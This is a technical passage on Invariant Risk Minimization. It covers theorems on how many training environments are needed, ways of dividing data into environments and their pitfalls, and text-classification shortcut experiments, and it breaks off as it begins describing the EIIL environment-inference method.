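$$Y^e = \gamma \cdot Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

$Z_1$ is the stable features and $Z_2$ the unstable ones. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$, but $Z_2$ may correlate with $Z_1$ or $\varepsilon$ in any way. The learner receives these features only through $X$, a list of $d$ numbers in which the linear map $S$ has mixed them. There must be a linear map that recovers $Z_1$ from $X$. In the thermometer regression, $Z_1$ is the severity of the infection, $Z_2$ is the thermometer reading, and $S$ leaves them unmixed.

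The theorem covers linear representations of rank $r$, which retain $r$ independent combinations of the $d$ inputs. Suppose such a representation gives an invariant predictor across the training environments. The predictor is then invariant in every environment that follows the equations, provided the training environments lie in "linear general position". In plain words, they have to differ from one another in enough independent ways, and there have to be more than

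$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them. For $d = 10$ and $r = 5$, the formula gives 7. (The definition of general position asks for more than this number, which means eight environments, while the theorem itself asks for "at least" seven.)

With squared loss, we can see where the number comes from. Up to a factor of 2, the gradient of the risk for a predictor $v$ in environment $e$ is

$$g^e(v) = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,v - \mathbb{E}[X^e Y^e].$$

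For $v$ to be invariant, the representation must discard $g^e(v)$ in every environment, since otherwise some classifier could lower the risk. A representation of rank $r$ discards only $d - r$ independent directions, so the gradients from all $k$ environments must lie in a subspace of that dimension. This imposes $r(k - d + r)$ conditions on $v$, which has only $d$ adjustable numbers. With more than $d$ conditions, an unstable predictor should meet them all only by coincidence. Rearranging $r(k - d + r) > d$ gives the formula and supports the stricter reading of eight environments.

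Fewer environments are needed when the representation retains more of the input. With ten inputs, the number falls from 20 at rank 1 to two at rank 10. Environments chosen at random almost always satisfy the other part of the condition, but two random halves of one dataset do not, because they have the same distribution.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the first linear experiments, the formula gives 12 for a representation that keeps only the ten causes among the 20 inputs, yet IRM came close to the true weights with three environments. The thermometer regression has $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so the condition requires four environments, but two were enough. If only $\sigma^2$ changes there, no number of environments satisfies the condition, because the gradient for the constant predictor $v = 0$ is $-(\sigma^2, 2\sigma^2)$, which always points in the same direction. Arjovsky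 and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic for this reason.

### Counting the unstable features

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that nothing in the IRM objective controls $r$, and that the required number of environments becomes extremely large for high-dimensional inputs. A 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 values, so even for a representation of rank 100, the formula requires more than 12,300 environments.

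They found a threshold that depends only on the number of unstable features. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the features are normally distributed around means that follow the label:

$$z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I), \qquad z_u \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_u^e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_s, z_u)$$

Here $z_s$ holds the stable features and $z_u$ holds the $d_u$ unstable ones, whose mean and variance depend on the environment. If $f$ is linear and each environment has unlimited data, then, except in coincidental cases, the global minimum of linear IRM is the optimal invariant predictor exactly when there are more than $d_u$ environments. With $d_u$ or fewer, some invariant predictor that uses unstable features has a lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor, and therefore a lower IRM objective.

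For example, suppose there are two equally common labels, one stable feature with mean $\pm 1$, and two unstable features, and that all three features have variance 1. The unstable features have means $\pm(1, 0.5)$ in one training environment and $\pm(0.5, 1)$ in the other. Each unstable feature is more informative in one environment than in the other, but their sum has mean $\pm 1.5$ in both, so it looks as stable as the truly stable feature.

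| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy if the unstable means change sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of the unstable features | 85.6% | 14.4% |
| Stable feature and sum | 92.8% | 46.6% |

All three rows are invariant across the two training environments, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest risk. Because the example is symmetric, ERM with a linear model selects the same predictor. The middle row shows that a predictor that ignores the stable feature entirely can have lower training risk than the correct solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that this can happen more generally when the unstable features are informative enough.

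A third environment with means $\pm(0.2, 0.4)$ would show that the sum is unstable, because its mean there is only 0.6. In general, a weighted combination $p \cdot z_u$ looks stable if $p \cdot \mu_u^e / \sigma_e^2$ is the same in every environment. The combination has $d_u$ weights, and each environment adds one equation that they must satisfy. As long as there are at least as many weights as equations, there is a solution that uses unstable features. With $d_u + 1$ environments, there is generally no such solution.

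Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on artificial data with three stable and six unstable features. The stable features allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, while the unstable ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations held. They ran IRM five times and reversed those correlations at test time. IRM did about as badly as ERM with fewer than six environments, but much better with more than six, when it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. It occasionally succeeded with exactly six, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that the optimiser can miss. (The formula of Arjovsky and colleagues gives 9 for this case.) Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and step size were carefully tuned.

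The threshold is lower than the one from the earlier formula, but it is still high if a photograph contains hundreds of features that vary from place to place. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more unstable features than there are environments.

### When the features mix in non-linear ways

Counting free directions no longer works when $f$ is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing the nearly invariant predictor mentioned earlier. They draw a ball around the mean of the unstable features for each label in each training environment. The predictor uses only the stable features inside the balls, but on unfamiliar data, which falls outside them, it uses all the features with the weights that ERM would choose.

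In high dimensions, almost all the training data falls inside the balls. With 100 unstable features of variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from its mean, and fewer than four examples in a million fall outside balls of radius 14.1. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of the share of examples outside the balls, while the reduction in training loss from using unstable features there shrinks only in proportion to that share. The faulty predictor can therefore have a better objective than the correct one, even at a large penalty weight. If the means in a new environment are far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the unstable correlations are also strongly reversed in that environment, the error rate can exceed 97%.

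This existence proof does not show that gradient descent would find such a predictor, and a network might instead extend the stable rule smoothly beyond the balls. But the training data are not enough to tell the two apart, so any guarantee requires an assumption about the network or the environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM, including REx.

"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" concludes that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the non-linear case. If the new environments resemble the training ones, ERM already does well, and if they don't, IRM can fail too. The two-bit example is a counterexample to the general form of this argument. Its environments all contain the same four inputs, so no test input is new, yet ERM relies on colour and fails when the correlation between colour and label reverses. Kamath and colleagues note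 that the construction behind the non-linear result relies on environments that barely overlap.

### When two environments are enough

In the two-bit family, any two environments with different colour error rates are enough to identify every invariant predictor. Kamath and colleagues proved this by going through the possible representations. A representation can only sort the four possible inputs into groups, and for it to be invariant, each group's average label must not depend on the colour's error rate. Only three groupings qualify: all the inputs together, by digit, or by whether digit and colour agree. Grouping by agreement gives no information about the label, so the only invariant predictors are the digit rule and the constant zero.

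The same paper extends the result to families in which a parameter $\theta$ controls the environment, such as the year or the dose of a drug. Suppose the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of $\theta$, meaning that a power series describes it near each point. If there are finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two training environments then have the same invariant predictors as the whole family. This is because a non-constant analytic function cannot keep the same value over a whole range of $\theta$. If the average label in some group of inputs varies across the family, it will almost surely differ between two environments picked at random. The inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so this almost surely holds for every such group at once.

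This argument is much weaker for the scalar test in IRMv1. Infinitely many predictors are candidates, so the proof requires training environments that fill a set of non-zero size, such as every $\theta$ in some interval. True invariance also requires this when the inputs are continuous. The difference is consistent with Arjovsky and colleagues' suggestion that testing a representation against a larger family of classifiers would eliminate more bad predictors with fewer environments.

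Continuous variation across environments does not guarantee that the training environments identify the invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues proved that there is a continuous family, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, in which even all the environments up to $\theta = 0.25$ fail to identify the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. For example, the colour might be wrong 20% of the time for every $\theta$ up to 0.25 and increasingly often after that, so the colour rule would be perfectly invariant in training. An analytic function cannot be constant over an interval and then change, but a hospital that replaces its scanner may produce such a change.

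### How much data each approach needs

Two environments in which the colour is wrong 20% and 21% of the time are enough if the averages are exact. In practice, that difference reaches two standard errors only with about 12,800 examples from each environment.

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues calculated how many examples IRM needs compared with ERM. The result depends on what changes between environments. If only the distribution of inputs changes, and every environment can produce every input, both methods approach the same correct predictor with similar amounts of data, so knowing the environments brings no clear benefit.

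The methods differ if some inputs are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it. ERM stays biased even with infinite data. For linear data like that of Arjovsky and colleagues, with the penalty held below a limit proportional to $\epsilon$, the squared distance between IRM's weights and the stable ones is at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, given more than

$$\frac{16L^4}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

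examples. $L$ is the largest gradient that any one example can contribute to the penalty, and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate predictors. With $L = 1$, a million candidates, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 28,000 examples. Halving the distance to the stable weights takes 16 times as many.

The guarantee also requires the environments to be at least as diverse as in the rank-1 version of linear general position, which takes more than $2d - 1$ of them. If the label depends on the stable features through a polynomial of degree $p$, the number of environments needed grows as $d^p$. The theorem excludes predictors with weights near zero, which rules out the constant solution by assumption. The revised paper corrects an error that Advait Parulekar and Sanjay Shakkottai found in the original proof, and its main findings are unchanged.

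Ahuja, Wang and colleagues tested the distinction on four versions of Colored MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. IRM and ERM performed similarly when the colour correlated with the label only because of how the images were selected. IRM did better on the other three versions, but when a hidden common cause linked colour and label, IRM's test error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

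Kamath and colleagues also cite this paper for the argument that IRM can beat ERM only if the environments' inputs overlap substantially. That would explain why IRM works in the two-bit example but has no guarantee against the construction with balls.

### When the stable features determine the label

A different problem arises if the stable features fully determine the label. Suppose the digit in the two-bit example is always right. The rule that predicts the sign of $X_1 + 0.5X_2$ then makes no errors in any environment, because the digit always outweighs the colour. The rule is therefore optimal everywhere when judged by error rate, and the invariance condition does not rule it out. But on a new input with $X_1 = 1$ and an unusually strong colour, $X_2 = -3$, the sum is $-0.5$ and the prediction is wrong.

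An information bottleneck can choose between such rules by favouring the representation that retains the least information about the input while still predicting the label. Here $X_1$ takes two values and $X_1 + 0.5X_2$ takes four, so the bottleneck selects the digit. In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues proved that in linear classification, adding such a constraint to the invariance condition can succeed where invariance alone fails, provided the stable features in the new environments stay within the range seen in training. IRM already succeeds when the stable features do not fully determine the label, and it still does with the constraint added.

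### Later theorems

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that the exact IRM problem has the lowest possible OOD risk without assuming linear or Gaussian data. They define the possible environments as all distributions in which the stable features $X_1$ have the same relationship with the label. For squared loss, the theorem has four conditions:

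- The representations that are invariant in training are exactly those that are invariant in all environments.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of the stable features.
- The representation has more dimensions than the stable features.
- The probability density of the label varies continuously with the label and the stable features.

For classification with cross-entropy, the last condition is instead that at least two labels must remain possible at every value of the stable features. This excludes the perfect digit in the example above.

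The first item on the list assumes most of what the linear theorems are meant to prove. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody knows which training environments would satisfy it in their general setting. Their result shows only that, given enough environments to identify the invariant representations, minimising training risk among those representations leads to the lowest OOD risk. It does not establish how many environments are enough, and it does not cover IRMv1 or predictors that are only nearly invariant.

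Other recent theorems replace the worst case with a random draw. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that training and future environments come from the same distribution over environments. The learner should have an error below some threshold $\tau$ in all but a small share of them. The number of environments this takes depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, $G$. This is the size of the largest set of environments that the available models can split in every possible way, with an error below $\tau - \alpha$ on any chosen subset and above $\tau$ on the rest. With $k$ training environments, the share on which the learned model fails is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most of the order of

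$$\frac{G \log^2 k + \log(1/\delta)}{k}.$$

A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general. $G$ is also at most a constant times $V\log(1/\alpha)$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. If all the environments are similar enough, $G$ is 1.

The method behind this guarantee minimises the largest error across the training environments and involves no invariance condition. Pooled ERM can fail here. If one model has a 30% error everywhere and another has no errors in half the environments and a 50% error in the rest, ERM picks the second because its average error is 25%. Worst-case training also kept the thermometer reading in the regression example, which is consistent with the guarantee because Dwork and colleagues promise good performance only in environments like those already sampled. A classifier that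 relies on grass would meet the guarantee if nearly every farm had grass.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, studies how many examples each environment should contribute when a model trains on the pooled data. To bring the bound on the average excess loss down to $\epsilon$, each of $k$ environments needs at least

$$\frac{a}{\epsilon^2 k} + \frac{b}{\epsilon}$$

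examples, where $a$ depends on the loss and the confidence level, and $b$ mainly on the flexibility of the model. More environments reduce the first term but not the second, so a very large number of tiny environments is not enough. Zheng describes the relationship as an inverse linear law. That is somewhat optimistic, because the derivation drops a term that shrinks only with the square root of $k$.

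For new environments, Zheng's bound adds the distance between the training and test distributions, which no amount of training data can remove. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) has a similar term, the distance from the test environment to the closest training environment. Adding an environment reduces this term only if it is closer to the test environment than any existing one. Zheng also cites a 2026 result by Zheng and Teng that a few environments can suffice if they differ enough from one another. Extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty, as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* does, cannot fully replace real differences between environments, because an extrapolated environment contains no new observations of how an unstable feature behaves.

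### Which assumptions can be checked?

Some of these conditions can be tested. Several people can label the same examples independently to show whether the labels are uncertain. Overlap can be measured by training a classifier to predict which environment an input came from. If it is nearly always right, the environments share few inputs. With photographs, the classifier may well succeed by recognising the camera, so the test is more informative on the representation than on raw pixels.

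Linear general position is partly testable, because the gradients $g^e(v)$ depend only on observed inputs and labels. If more than one predictor satisfies the invariance condition in every training environment, the environments are not diverse enough to identify a single predictor. If exactly one does, it is the stable predictor only if the linear model is right.

Whether the sampling assumption of Dwork and colleagues is plausible depends on how the data were collected. It is reasonable for hospitals drawn at random from a national register, but doubtful for hospitals included because they agreed to share their records.

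The number of unstable features is harder to establish, because nobody observes them separately in an image or a text. A finite set of environments also cannot show that the data varies analytically, since both analytic and non-analytic continuous curves pass through any finite set of points. A more direct check is to leave one environment out of training and test whether the supposedly invariant predictor is well calibrated there. If it is not, the remaining environments were not sufficient. Good calibration is evidence only for changes similar to the one held out.

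## How should training data be divided into environments?

Invariance methods compare environments to identify which correlations to drop, so they depend heavily on how the data is divided. A partition is useful only if the unwanted correlation varies between environments and the wanted one stays the same.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, state both requirements using $H(Y \mid A)$, the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any predictor can reach from the information $A$. If $E$ is the environment, the requirements are

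$$H(Y \mid X_{\text{stable}}, E) = H(Y \mid X_{\text{stable}}), \qquad H(Y \mid X_{\text{spurious}}, E) < H(Y \mid X_{\text{spurious}}).$$

Knowing the environment must not help predict the label once the stable features are known, but it must help when only a spurious feature is known. Lin and colleagues proved that, for a learner that picks from a list of separate features, their own method drops stable features if the first condition fails and keeps spurious ones if the second fails.

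The second condition can hold by only a small margin. In the main two-bit example, the colour disagrees with the label 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The lowest possible loss on the pooled data is 0.6098 bits when predicting from colour alone and 0.5955 bits when the environment is also known, a difference of about 0.014 bits.

### Random halves

Suppose someone shuffles these two environments together and deals the examples into two random halves. The colour is now wrong 15% of the time in each half, so the average of $X_2Y$ is 0.7 in both. For the colour rule $0.7\,X_2$, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is

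$$0.7^2 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0$$

in both halves, whereas in the original environments it was $-0.07$ and $+0.07$. The colour rule now passes the test exactly. Its total training loss is 0.51 and the digit rule's is 0.75, so no penalty weight makes the digit rule win. The ERM rule also passes and has a lower loss than either, so IRMv1 simply returns the ERM solution.

The small chance differences between real halves don't help. With 25,000 examples in each half, the difference in colour error has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and the difference in digit error about 0.4. A very large penalty weight would only magnify these differences, which affect the digit slightly more than the colour.

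Regrouping can also strengthen the signal by making the environments differ more. *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2022) reports an experiment on digits whose backgrounds usually match the label. In one version, 1% of the images in the first environment and 2% in the second had shuffled backgrounds. In the other, all the images with shuffled backgrounds were in one environment, and IRM did significantly better on new backgrounds. If the environments were equal in size, this regrouping would change the rates from 1% and 2% to 0% and 3%, tripling the gap.

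### Splits that depend on the label

A partition can also make the wrong feature look stable. Suppose we compare each coloured digit with its recorded label and assign it to one of two environments. The first environment gets 60% of the examples where digit and label agree, but only 20% of those where they disagree. This split leaves the pooled data unchanged.

| | First cabinet | Second cabinet |
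|---|---|---|
| Digit disagrees with label | 10% | 40% |
| Colour disagrees with label | 15% | 15% |
| Gradient for the digit rule, $0.5\,X_1$ | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| Gradient for the colour rule, $0.7\,X_2$ | 0 | 0 |

When the cabinets are the environments, the only weighted sums of digit and colour that pass the test are the colour rule and the constant zero. A large penalty weight therefore pushes the model to rely less on the digit and more on the colour.

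Splitting on the label alone causes a different problem. If 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones go into the first environment, a digit that indicates $+1$ is right 92% of the time there and 43% of the time in the second. No predictor is invariant, since even the best constant prediction differs between the environments. The scalar test in IRMv1 does not detect this, because the digit and the colour still agree with the label equally often in both environments. IRMv1 therefore returns the ERM solution again.

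Lin and colleagues advise against splitting data by any direct cause or effect of the label. The time and place of a photograph are suitable if they are related to the label only through the stable features. In one experiment, they used an algorithm to divide satellite data into environments, then tested the model on land cover in Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% when the algorithm used location and 62.5% when it used climate. They attribute the difference to climate being informative about land cover in its own right. Location is surely informative too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

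Their advice is safe but stricter than necessary. If we split the two-bit data by whether the colour agrees with the label, the colour error is 0% in one environment and 100% in the other, while the digit error is 25% in both. This partition is ideal even though it depends on the label, because the split is unrelated to both the digit and the balance of labels. But making it requires knowing in advance that colour is the shortcut.

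Sometimes no partition works, because the relationship between the label and its causes differs between environments. In *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues argue that IRM can then constrain the predictor too much, and they propose requiring only partial invariance.

### Partitions that people use

Most partitions come from whatever information someone recorded when collecting the data. The table gives plausible strengths and weaknesses of the common choices.

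| Environment | Shortcuts it can expose | Shortcuts it can miss | How the wanted link may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Scanner settings, local note templates | Signs of treatment that appear in every hospital's images | Hospitals diagnose by different criteria |
| Camera site | Background, lighting, angle | Infrared images of nocturnal species at every site | The mix of species differs |
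| Country | Landscape, local products | Habits common to all photographers | The same word covers different things |
| Year | Fashions, old equipment | Anything that changes only after the last training year | Someone revises the label definitions |
| Reviewer | Personal phrases and topics | Conventions that all reviewers follow | One person's four stars are another's three |
| Text source | Format, length, subject | Habits that the annotators' instructions encouraged | Sources apply different labelling rules |
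| Demographic group | Words or features tied to a group | Shortcuts that work equally well for every group | The same words carry different meanings |

IRM can still rely on a shortcut that is stable across the chosen environments, as an experiment on toxic online comments shows. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) reports that information about sensitive groups was somewhat predictive, but to a different degree in each environment, and IRM relied on it less than ERM did. IRM instead used comment length, which doesn't make a comment toxic but was an invariant feature across those environments. Using length may still be fairer than using group membership.

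Dividing data by source doesn't help rule out a spurious feature that appears in only one source. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, consider a model that looks for mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two sites, one of which deliberately collected notes with such mentions. The model may learn to recognise that site by a characteristic acronym. If the acronym never appears at the other site, the invariance condition can't compare its relationship to the label across sites, so it can't rule the acronym out, just as it couldn't rule out a local watermark on photographs.

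Tan and colleagues tested this kind of shift on three text datasets. During training, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the pattern reversed at test time. Accuracy on the worst-performing group averaged 57% for ERM and 59% for IRM, a difference within the usual variation between runs. Discarding training examples to remove the link between source and label gave 65%. When the source predicts the label, using source labels to balance the data may therefore work better than using them in an invariance penalty.

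The boundaries between environments also matter when the variable used to divide the data is continuous. Lin and colleagues predicted house prices by training on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and testing on newer ones. They normalised prices among houses built in the same year, which removes much of the year's direct effect on the label. With five ten-year environments, IRM had a mean squared error of 0.446, against 0.476 for ERM, but did slightly worse than ERM in the worst test period (0.682 against 0.670). An algorithm that chose its own boundaries from the same years reduced these errors to 0.334 and 0.482.

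Narrower environments preserve more of the variation but contain fewer examples. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a minimum size and repeatedly merge the smallest environment into its nearest neighbour until all are large enough. Merging stabilises the penalty but can hide a shortcut by averaging away differences between environments. For example, merging two equally large environments with colour errors of 10% and 20% creates one with an error of 15%.

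### Errors in the environment labels

Records of where data came from contain mistakes, and random mistakes act like partial shuffling. If a share $q$ of the examples in each two-bit environment carries the other environment's label, the gap in colour error is multiplied by $1 - 2q$. The colour rule $0.7\,X_2$ and the ERM rule each have equal and opposite gradients in the two environments, so their penalties are multiplied by $(1-2q)^2$. The last column below gives the penalty weight at which the digit rule overtakes the ERM rule.

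| Wrong environment labels | Gap in colour error | Penalty on $0.7\,X_2$ | Penalty weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 0.0098 | 87 |
| 10% | 8 points | 0.0063 | 136 |
| 25% | 5 points | 0.0025 | 349 |
| 40% | 2 points | 0.0004 | 2,180 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | none is enough |

With exact averages, a larger penalty weight can compensate for any mixing of environments that is less than complete. In a finite sample, it also amplifies chance differences between environments. Mistakes in assigning records to environments are worse when they depend on the label. For example, if a hospital group moves the records of its sickest patients to a central site, the recorded site is partly an effect of the diagnosis, and the correlation the model should learn can then vary between sites.

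In *Environment Agnostic Invariant Risk Minimization for Classification of Sequential Datasets*, Venkateswaran, Muthusamy and colleagues (2021) found that methods using environment labels are sensitive to errors in how the data is divided. Labelling errors also affect domain-adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to identify the environment from the representation while the main network is trained to prevent this. In *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attribute much of this method's instability to wrong environment labels and an overconfident second network. They train the second network towards probabilities short of complete certainty, which helped most when the environment labels were very noisy.

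### Checking a partition

One way to check some of this before training is to build a simple model that sees only the suspected shortcut, such as colour or text length, and compare its error rate across environments. Repeating the comparison with randomly reassigned environment labels shows how large a gap chance alone produces. Experiments with Fish, a gradient-matching algorithm, also used random groups as a check. With 1,000 examples per environment and an error rate near 15%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 percentage points, so a 10-point gap would stand out clearly but a 2-point gap would not.

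The same comparison with a model that is given only the wanted feature, such as greyscale digits, tests the other requirement. This model's error rate should not vary across environments. On most real data, though, nobody can isolate the wanted feature.

Testing whether a classifier can identify the environment from the inputs can mislead in both directions. A classifier might recognise each camera perfectly even if every shortcut is equally strong at every site. In the two-bit example, the best possible classifier identifies the environment only 52.5% of the time, although the partition is exactly what IRM needs. The environments there differ in how colour relates to the label, which the inputs alone barely reveal.

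*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* uses a criterion that is easier to check: the splitting variable should be independent of the label. Under standard assumptions about the causal graph, such a variable adds nothing to the prediction once the stable features are known. The two cabinets violate one of those assumptions, faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly. Each cabinet contains equal numbers of positive and negative labels, so the partition passes the check even though it is harmful. The check can also reject a good partition. For example, a split by city fails if a stable risk factor, and therefore the disease, is more common in one city, even though the link between them may be the same everywhere.

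### Environments built around a known bias

In experiments, researchers can avoid these problems by choosing a shortcut and building environments in which its strength differs. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Models often find shortcuts in this task, such as the word "not" in a hypothesis, which frequently indicates a contradiction.

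Researchers began with pairs of single letters and an extra letter as the shortcut. When the shortcut was reversed at test time, ERM scored 0% and IRM 100%. They then added an artificial marker to real sentences and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

The last stage used two biases already in the data. One was the hypothesis bias described above, and the other was the tendency of sentence pairs that share many words to be labelled as entailment. To build environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model on only the biased features, then sorted the examples by whether its prediction was right, wrong or too uncertain to count. They mixed these groups so that, among examples with a clear bias, the bias pointed to the right label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

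| Shortcut and test data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial marker, right 80% of the time | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| Artificial marker, right 33% of the time | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Artificial marker, always wrong | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Hypothesis bias, helpful | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| Hypothesis bias, misleading | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Word overlap, helpful | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Word overlap, misleading | 62.7 | 64.1 |

(The first five rows show accuracy and the last two show macro F1, which gives each class equal weight. All scores are percentages.) IRM outperformed ERM by only 1.5 to 4.3 points when the shortcut was misleading, and for the natural biases the gains were about as large as the variation between runs. It did no better than ERM on two outside benchmarks designed to expose such biases.

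Dranker and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to ERM's limited reliance on the shortcut. A model trained without the artificial marker reached about 90% accuracy, while the marker alone was right 80% of the time. The natural biases pose another difficulty, because human annotators disagreed much more about test examples where the hypothesis bias was misleading. If the same is true of the training data, the environment with more such examples also has noisier labels, so the correlation the model should learn is weaker there.

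They also varied the prevalence of the bias (the share of examples with any clear bias) while keeping it equal in the two environments. IRM improved as prevalence rose. The two-bit example suggests why. If only half the examples have a colour and the colour rule predicts zero for the rest, the rule's advantage over a constant prediction halves but its squared gradients fall to a quarter, so the penalty weight needed to remove it doubles. With the smaller training sets in these tests, some IRM runs on the natural biases collapsed to near-chance accuracy.

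All the environments used by Dranker and colleagues differed in bias strength by design, so their results give no evidence about partitioning data by genre. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* later summarised this work inaccurately, as finding limited benefits from using natural text genres as environments.

### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Grunenwald and colleagues, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found much larger gains. They took fixed text representations from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The three tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance. For each task they created a shortcut in three ways:

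- **Label-generated:** they inserted a word that depends on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong, so that the text itself was a less reliable guide.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the recorded label and the inserted word. The word misreported that variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
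- **Selection bias:** they inserted nothing, but chose examples so that an existing property, the star rating or the length of the text, fitted the label 70% or 90% of the time.

At test, they reversed each shortcut completely. The table shows test accuracy for ERM, then IRM.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
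| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points in all nine settings. On data resembling the training environments, it lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points.

The gains under confounding are less certain than the others. Grunenwald and colleagues also tried four penalty weights at four levels of label noise, averaging over different shortcut strengths. In their table, ERM was about 1 to 3 points more accurate than the best IRM setting in every confounding comparison, although they write that IRM consistently beat ERM. They also chose the main penalty weight, 100, by its accuracy on the reversed test data.

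In the same trials, IRM's advantage over ERM depended on label noise. For news topics with the label-generated shortcut and no label noise, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3% at the chosen weight. With 25% of the labels wrong, ERM fell to 30.9% while IRM scored 80.5%. This may explain much of the contrast with the results of Dranker and colleagues, in whose data the real sentences predicted the label better than the artificial marker did. IRM helps most when the shortcut predicts the training labels better than the real content does.

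Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the gap in shortcut strength between the environments while keeping the average fixed. IRM's test accuracy began to improve when the gap was small and tended to rise as the gap widened.

A more natural task was to predict which of two professions a short biography described, with gender as the shortcut. Biographies matched the profession's more common gender 99% of the time in one environment, 80% in the other and never in the test data. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The gain averaged 43.9 points for professions with similar biographies, such as physician and nurse, and 26.9 points for dissimilar ones, such as rapper and nurse. But for attorney and paralegal, IRM scored only 47.1%, worse than guessing. For DJ and paralegal, the gain was 6.6 points, half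 its standard deviation.

The actor-name experiment was less favourable. Grunenwald and colleagues changed 5% of the film reviews, putting Morgan Freeman's name mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones. A misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy by an average of 18.6 points, and IRM's by 14.6 points at a penalty weight of 10 and 4.9 at a weight of 100. Overall test accuracy was 73.9% for ERM, 74.5% for IRM at the lower weight and 70.4% at the higher.

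The 4.9-point figure also understates how much IRM depended on the names. At the higher weight, a misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive ones by 5.1, so the two effects partly cancelled in the average. The model had begun to treat Sandler's name as a sign of a good review.

The researchers already knew the shortcut when they chose every partition in the study, so the results show what IRM can do with a well-chosen partition, but not whether dividing data by hospital or publication year would produce one. The class proportions also stayed the same in training and test. This matters for film genres, where the label influences the text, because the best prediction from the same words would change if thrillers became more common. Finally, a linear classifier on fixed features is far less able to memorise its training labels than a fully fine-tuned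 language model, in which memorisation can make the IRM penalty vanish.

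## Can environments be found when the data has no labels for them?

Environment inference algorithms try to find a useful partition of the data from inputs and labels alone, when the shortcut is unknown and there is no record of where the data came from. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) introduced the best-known method, EIIL.

EIIL turns IRM around. IRM takes the partition as given and looks for a model with a small invariance penalty, while EIIL takes a model as given and looks for the partition that makes its penalty large. It has three steps:

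1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM, and freeze it.
2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to solve
$$\max_q \sum_e \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,g_i\right|,$$
where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the dummy classifier in IRMv1. Then draw an environment for each example from its probabilities.
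3. Discard the reference model and train a new one with IRM, or with any other method that needs environments.

### The split on two-bit data

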